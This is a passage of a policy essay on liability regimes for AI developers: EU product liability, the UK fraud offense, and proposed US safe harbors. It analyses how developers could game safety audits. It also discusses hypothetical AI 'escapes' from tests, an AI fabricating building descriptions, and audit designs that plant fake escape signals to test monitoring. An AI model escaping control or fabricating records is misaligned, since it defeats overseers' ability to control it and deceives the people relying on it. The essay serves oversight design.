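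A verdict under the directive is poor evidence of whether an AI system's maker had a good process. If a defective system gives a dangerous diet plan to someone with kidney disease, its maker is liable even if it tested the system thoroughly. A maker that did no testing owes nothing if its system hurts nobody.

A company's process can still come up in court. If a claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The judge will presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defense.

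Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, chiefly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face couldn't use it, and neither could the valuation firm's client, who lost only money.

Britain took the opposite approach to fraud. Under a law in force since September 1, 2025, a large organization commits an offense if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it or its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew about the fraud. To avoid liability, the organization has to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets.

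A US court could convict the appraisal company whose own auditors caught an appraiser faking visits, and then reduce its fine because of the audits. Under the British offense, those audits might lead to an acquittal, but the company would probably be convicted if all it had done was make its appraisers sign an anti-fraud policy.

A complete defense gives companies a strong reason to build good procedures, but a jury has to judge those procedures after they have failed to stop a fraud. The offense also requires a human fraudster. If the AI system had made up the building descriptions without anyone knowing, there would have been no fraud for the company to prevent.

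### Would a safe harbor work?

Some legislators would go further and create a safe harbor, which would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they follow approved procedures. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

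The bill would mostly reward developers for publishing. It would remove liability for negligence where the potential harm is greatest. If a developer restarted a dangerous test after two escapes and a disaster followed, the victims would have to prove recklessness, not just carelessness.

A safe harbor for developers that pass an independent audit would be better. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defense in some injury suits. In August 2026, the legislature approved a version that would create a framework for independent safety assessments, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

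The best argument for such a safe harbor is that it would free developers from Garrett and Mitchell's "compliance trap", because an audit that found failings would no longer help only plaintiffs. Smaller developers would also know what they had to do.

The effect of a safe harbor on safety would depend on how good the audit was. Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and proper monitoring would cut this to 2 percent at a cost of $20 million a year. Without a safe harbor, the developer expects to pay $50 million a year if it doesn't monitor and $30 million if it does, so it monitors. Now suppose that passing a $2 million audit removes all liability, and the auditor only reads documents. The developer can write a good monitoring policy, ignore it, and pay $2 million for the audit instead of $22 million for the audit and the monitoring.

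A better auditor would discover the missing monitoring with probability *q*, and the developer would then lose its protection. Ignoring the policy would cost 2 + 50*q* million dollars on average. This exceeds $22 million only if *q* is above 40 percent, so an auditor who misses most sham programs could leave the public worse off than no safe harbor would.

Developers could lower *q* by choosing a lenient auditor. Illinois bans financial ties and payments that depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Developers could also write vague frameworks that are easy to satisfy, or assign extra staff to monitoring in the weeks when the auditor visits.

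Developers could also limit what the auditor examines. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular behavior in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. That review was voluntary, and its limits don't make its findings wrong, but an audit with the same limits shouldn't protect anyone from a lawsuit.

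An auditor could do better by testing the process directly, much as a firm can plant errors in drafts to test its reviewers. With the board's permission, the auditor could plant 20 realistic signs of an escape over a year, without telling staff when, and count how many are reported within a day to someone with the authority to stop a test. A developer could pass by training its staff to escalate everything, so the auditor would also have to count false alarms.

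A partial safe harbor would be less risky than a complete one. In this example, if passing the audit reduced damages by less than half, monitoring would still pay for itself even if the auditor never caught anyone. But a reduction that small would probably not solve the problem Arlen identified, that a firm can lose money by exposing its own failures.

Legislators could address this with two discounts, a small one for passing an audit and a much larger one for promptly reporting an escape that outsiders hadn't discovered. The US sentencing guidelines already work roughly this way. A good policy is easier to fake than a detailed report of a real failure. However, a developer might report minor escapes to earn credit and keep quiet about the worst one, so it should lose the whole discount if it is found to have hidden anything serious.
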